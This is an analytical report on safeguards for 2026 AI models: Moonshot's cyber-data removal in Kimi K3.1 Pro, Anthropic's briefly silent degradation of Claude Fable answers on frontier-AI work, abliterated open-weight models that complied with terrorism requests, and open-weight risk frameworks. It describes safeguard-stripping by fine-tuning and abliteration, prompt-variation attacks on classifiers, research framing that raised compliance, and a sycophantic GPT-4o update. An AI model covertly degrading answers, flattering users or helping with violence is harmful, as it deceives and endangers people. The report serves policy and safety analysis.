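Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from training while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or search for vulnerabilities.

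Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rising steadily with more post-training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is used between pre-training and the final stages, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It then removed both. This removal was more limited than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began. The launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, so it presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training.

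Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test in which the model had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If all three scores come from the same test, the new training would have added 57.5 points without the removal and 48 with it, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase.

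Even that sixth is uncertain. Maier does not give the number of tasks, but the three scores match 19, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21. Larger tests could produce the same percentages. With 21 tasks, though, the removal would have made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. On the other hand, allowing three attempts makes the gap look smaller. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 54% and 43%.

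Maier describes no attempt to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. Such a test would matter more if the removal had been deeper, since an attacker who fully reversed it would gain 9.5 points on a model that already solves 81% of the tasks. The attacker could probably do this by putting security tasks back into the reinforcement learning, which was one source of the ability. Writing exploits also depends on reading code closely and finding bugs, which any good programming model has to do. The high remaining score suggests that hacking is more like the Perl skill that Proud and Fram could not separate from related languages than like specialised facts about viruses.

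Moonshot's version without the removal is a proper control, which makes this the best-documented case of a safeguard on a commercial open-weight model, but Moonshot did not release that version. Maier also reports no matching comparison for general coding or defensive work, so the effect on honest users is unknown. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that few people review, but a model worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing defenders which flaws are serious.

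The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into over many steps. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, and that neither completed the hardest range. AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Outside testing of its predecessor, K3, was more limited. An assessment published by NIST, the US standards institute, estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 exploit tasks, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

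The AISI result is compatible with Moonshot's stated aim. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released at least three months before it, and it published K3.1 Pro's weights five months after Mythos 5 came out. In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. But a rule that only requires open models to stay behind closed ones sets no absolute limit on how dangerous they can be. As closed models improve, the rule permits increasingly dangerous open releases a few months later, without the monitoring that a closed developer can apply.

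### Claude Fable: a safeguard users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but keeps its weights private, so it can apply safeguards to individual requests. Three of these safeguards were visible to users from the start. When a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

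Section 1.5 of Fable's system card, the technical document released with the model, described a further safeguard that the launch announcement left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the section in full. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with pre-training pipelines, distributed training systems or the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA. Locket's adapters, described earlier, also limit a model for particular customers, but they make it refuse openly.

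Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. It was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms also already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the least scrupulous developers were the most likely to ignore that ban.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This was an estimate published at launch, not a measured rate. It sounds negligible, but an average over all customers hides the effect on those concerned. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would act on

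$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%}=30\%$$

of their requests. Heavy users would see a smaller share. The estimate also doesn't separate correct triggers from false ones. If only one request in 10,000 truly concerned frontier development, a safeguard that acted on three in 10,000 would be wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

The essay raises two main objections. First, the safeguard's boundary is blurred, because much AI safety research involves training and examining language models, and Anthropic's earlier classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. Second, the safeguard acts silently, which makes such mistakes impossible to correct. Complaints about visible refusals had helped Anthropic improve its classifiers, but users can't report a false trigger they don't know about. The safeguard's scope could also grow without anyone outside the company noticing. Several safety researchers consulted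 for the essay could not tell whether the safeguard would affect their work and hesitated to use Fable at all, so it could hinder research even where it never acted.

Degrading answers silently may be more secure than notifying the user. Automated attacks on safeguards often try many versions of a prompt and keep those that don't trigger a warning, and a slightly worse answer gives the attacker much less to go on than an explicit notice. The essay makes this argument on Anthropic's behalf but also points out a weakness in it. If silence protects better, it is odd to use it for AI research and not for biological weapons. One commenter thought a well-funded competitor would soon learn to recognise the degraded answers. Another doubted this, since a competitor who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare them with.

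Anthropic reversed the decision by 11 June. Requests about frontier development now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests do. According to replies to the essay, the company accepted a much higher rate of false triggers in exchange for showing the notice, and hoped to reduce the rate later. The security argument may explain the higher rate, because a provider needs a wider margin around a trigger once attackers can see where it lies. One commenter received the notice while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good, so the commenter would not have noticed the switch without it.

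That anecdote is the only direct observation of a false trigger in this episode. Anthropic's estimate covers how much traffic it expected to affect, but not how much worse the answers would become, how many users were affected before the reversal, or whether any competitor was slowed down. Only the company has the records needed to answer these questions. The episode does show that users care about whether a safeguard is visible as well as how often it triggers, so hiding one can have a downside that none of the benign fine-tuning tests measured.

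### Modified models in circulation

A service can change a disputed safeguard in days, but a publisher of weights can't. *Open Technical Problems* shows why by contrasting two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. The paper also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

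Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a safeguard, because a professional team can do it once and publish the modified copy. If removal costs $10,000 and 10,000 people download the copy, the attack budget works out to $1 per person.

*TamperBench* and similar studies made their own modified models. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot test of 27 models, two of them abliterated. The London-based non-profit sent the models almost 2,500 requests for help with terrorism or violent extremism. Each request was a single question in English, and the testers did not try again after a refusal. The abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of their requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. If every model received the same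 number of requests, and the two abliterated models refused every request they didn't comply with, the other 25 refused about 61% on average.

That average is a poor substitute for results from the two abliterated models' originals, which the announcement doesn't give separately. Abliteration changes little in a model that already refuses few requests, and many of the unmodified models were far from safe. About a third of all responses gave help beyond what a web search would easily provide, and 15% began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Two ordinary models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom with the two abliterated models.

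The pilot also found that presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Anyone can claim to be doing research, so the claim is a poor basis for granting access. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

The pilot included only two abliterated models, too few to represent those in circulation, and covered only 26 of 151 planned types of misuse. Tech Against Terrorism regards its results as a minimum because real users can rephrase a question and try again. The organisation campaigns for governments to treat abliterated models as a national security concern, so independent replication would be valuable.

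Nobody has good figures on how people use modified models after downloading them, and developers can't collect them because they receive no logs from copies running elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths and involving at least 11 tools. It does not say in its announcement how many of those tools had lost their safeguards, or whether the attackers would have managed without AI. Someone who tries to remove a safeguard and gives up leaves no public record, so outsiders can't distinguish a safeguard that deters attackers from one that nobody has tried to break. A lack of reported misuse after a release is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards work.

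### What guidance asks of open-weight developers

Since nobody can recall published weights or watch how people use them, current guidance recommends doing most of the safeguarding work before release. *Open Technical Problems* sets out 16 research problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing modified copies afterwards. The goal is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious, rather than to guarantee a permanent safeguard. The paper also calls for more openness about methods. Model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took, which makes it hard to tell why filtering succeeded in *Deep Ignorance* but not on gpt-oss.

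As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, and that tamper-resistant training is promising but has been hard to make robust. The report suggests giving auditors full access before release and then opening the model to progressively larger groups. It does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

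The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is the most specific of the three. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation working on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Their central demand is that developers judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, not by how it behaves when released. They consider tests of dangerous ability after adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. Tests of the safeguards should also cover other changes to the model, including steering, pruning, merging and distillation. The result places the model in one of three zones:

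| Zone | Risk, including from modified copies | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Full publication of the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with added safeguards | Staged or restricted, such as access for vetted researchers or through a service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended until the developer has re-evaluated the model |

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach the stricter zones at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw access. They also want developers to report wider uncertainty for open models, because tests have often overstated how long safeguards last. A material change in training data, methods or tools should lead to new tests.

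OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which the framework cites as an example of worst-case testing, comes close to this standard for dangerous abilities. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro measure the model as released, not how capable a maliciously fine-tuned copy would be, which matters most for the green zone. AISI found that the unmodified model already performs like a leading closed model from five months earlier, which makes testing a fine-tuned copy more pressing.

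The zones leave much to the developer's judgement. The framework takes red lines for particular fields from a companion document, but it gives no formula for weighing a model's abilities against the attackers who might use it and society's capacity to cope. It allows for different organisations reaching different conclusions about the same model. It is also voluntary, and one of the organisations that wrote it sells the kind of model it covers.

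Z.AI presents its own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered access through its service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, but it doesn't make the weights harder to modify once they are public.
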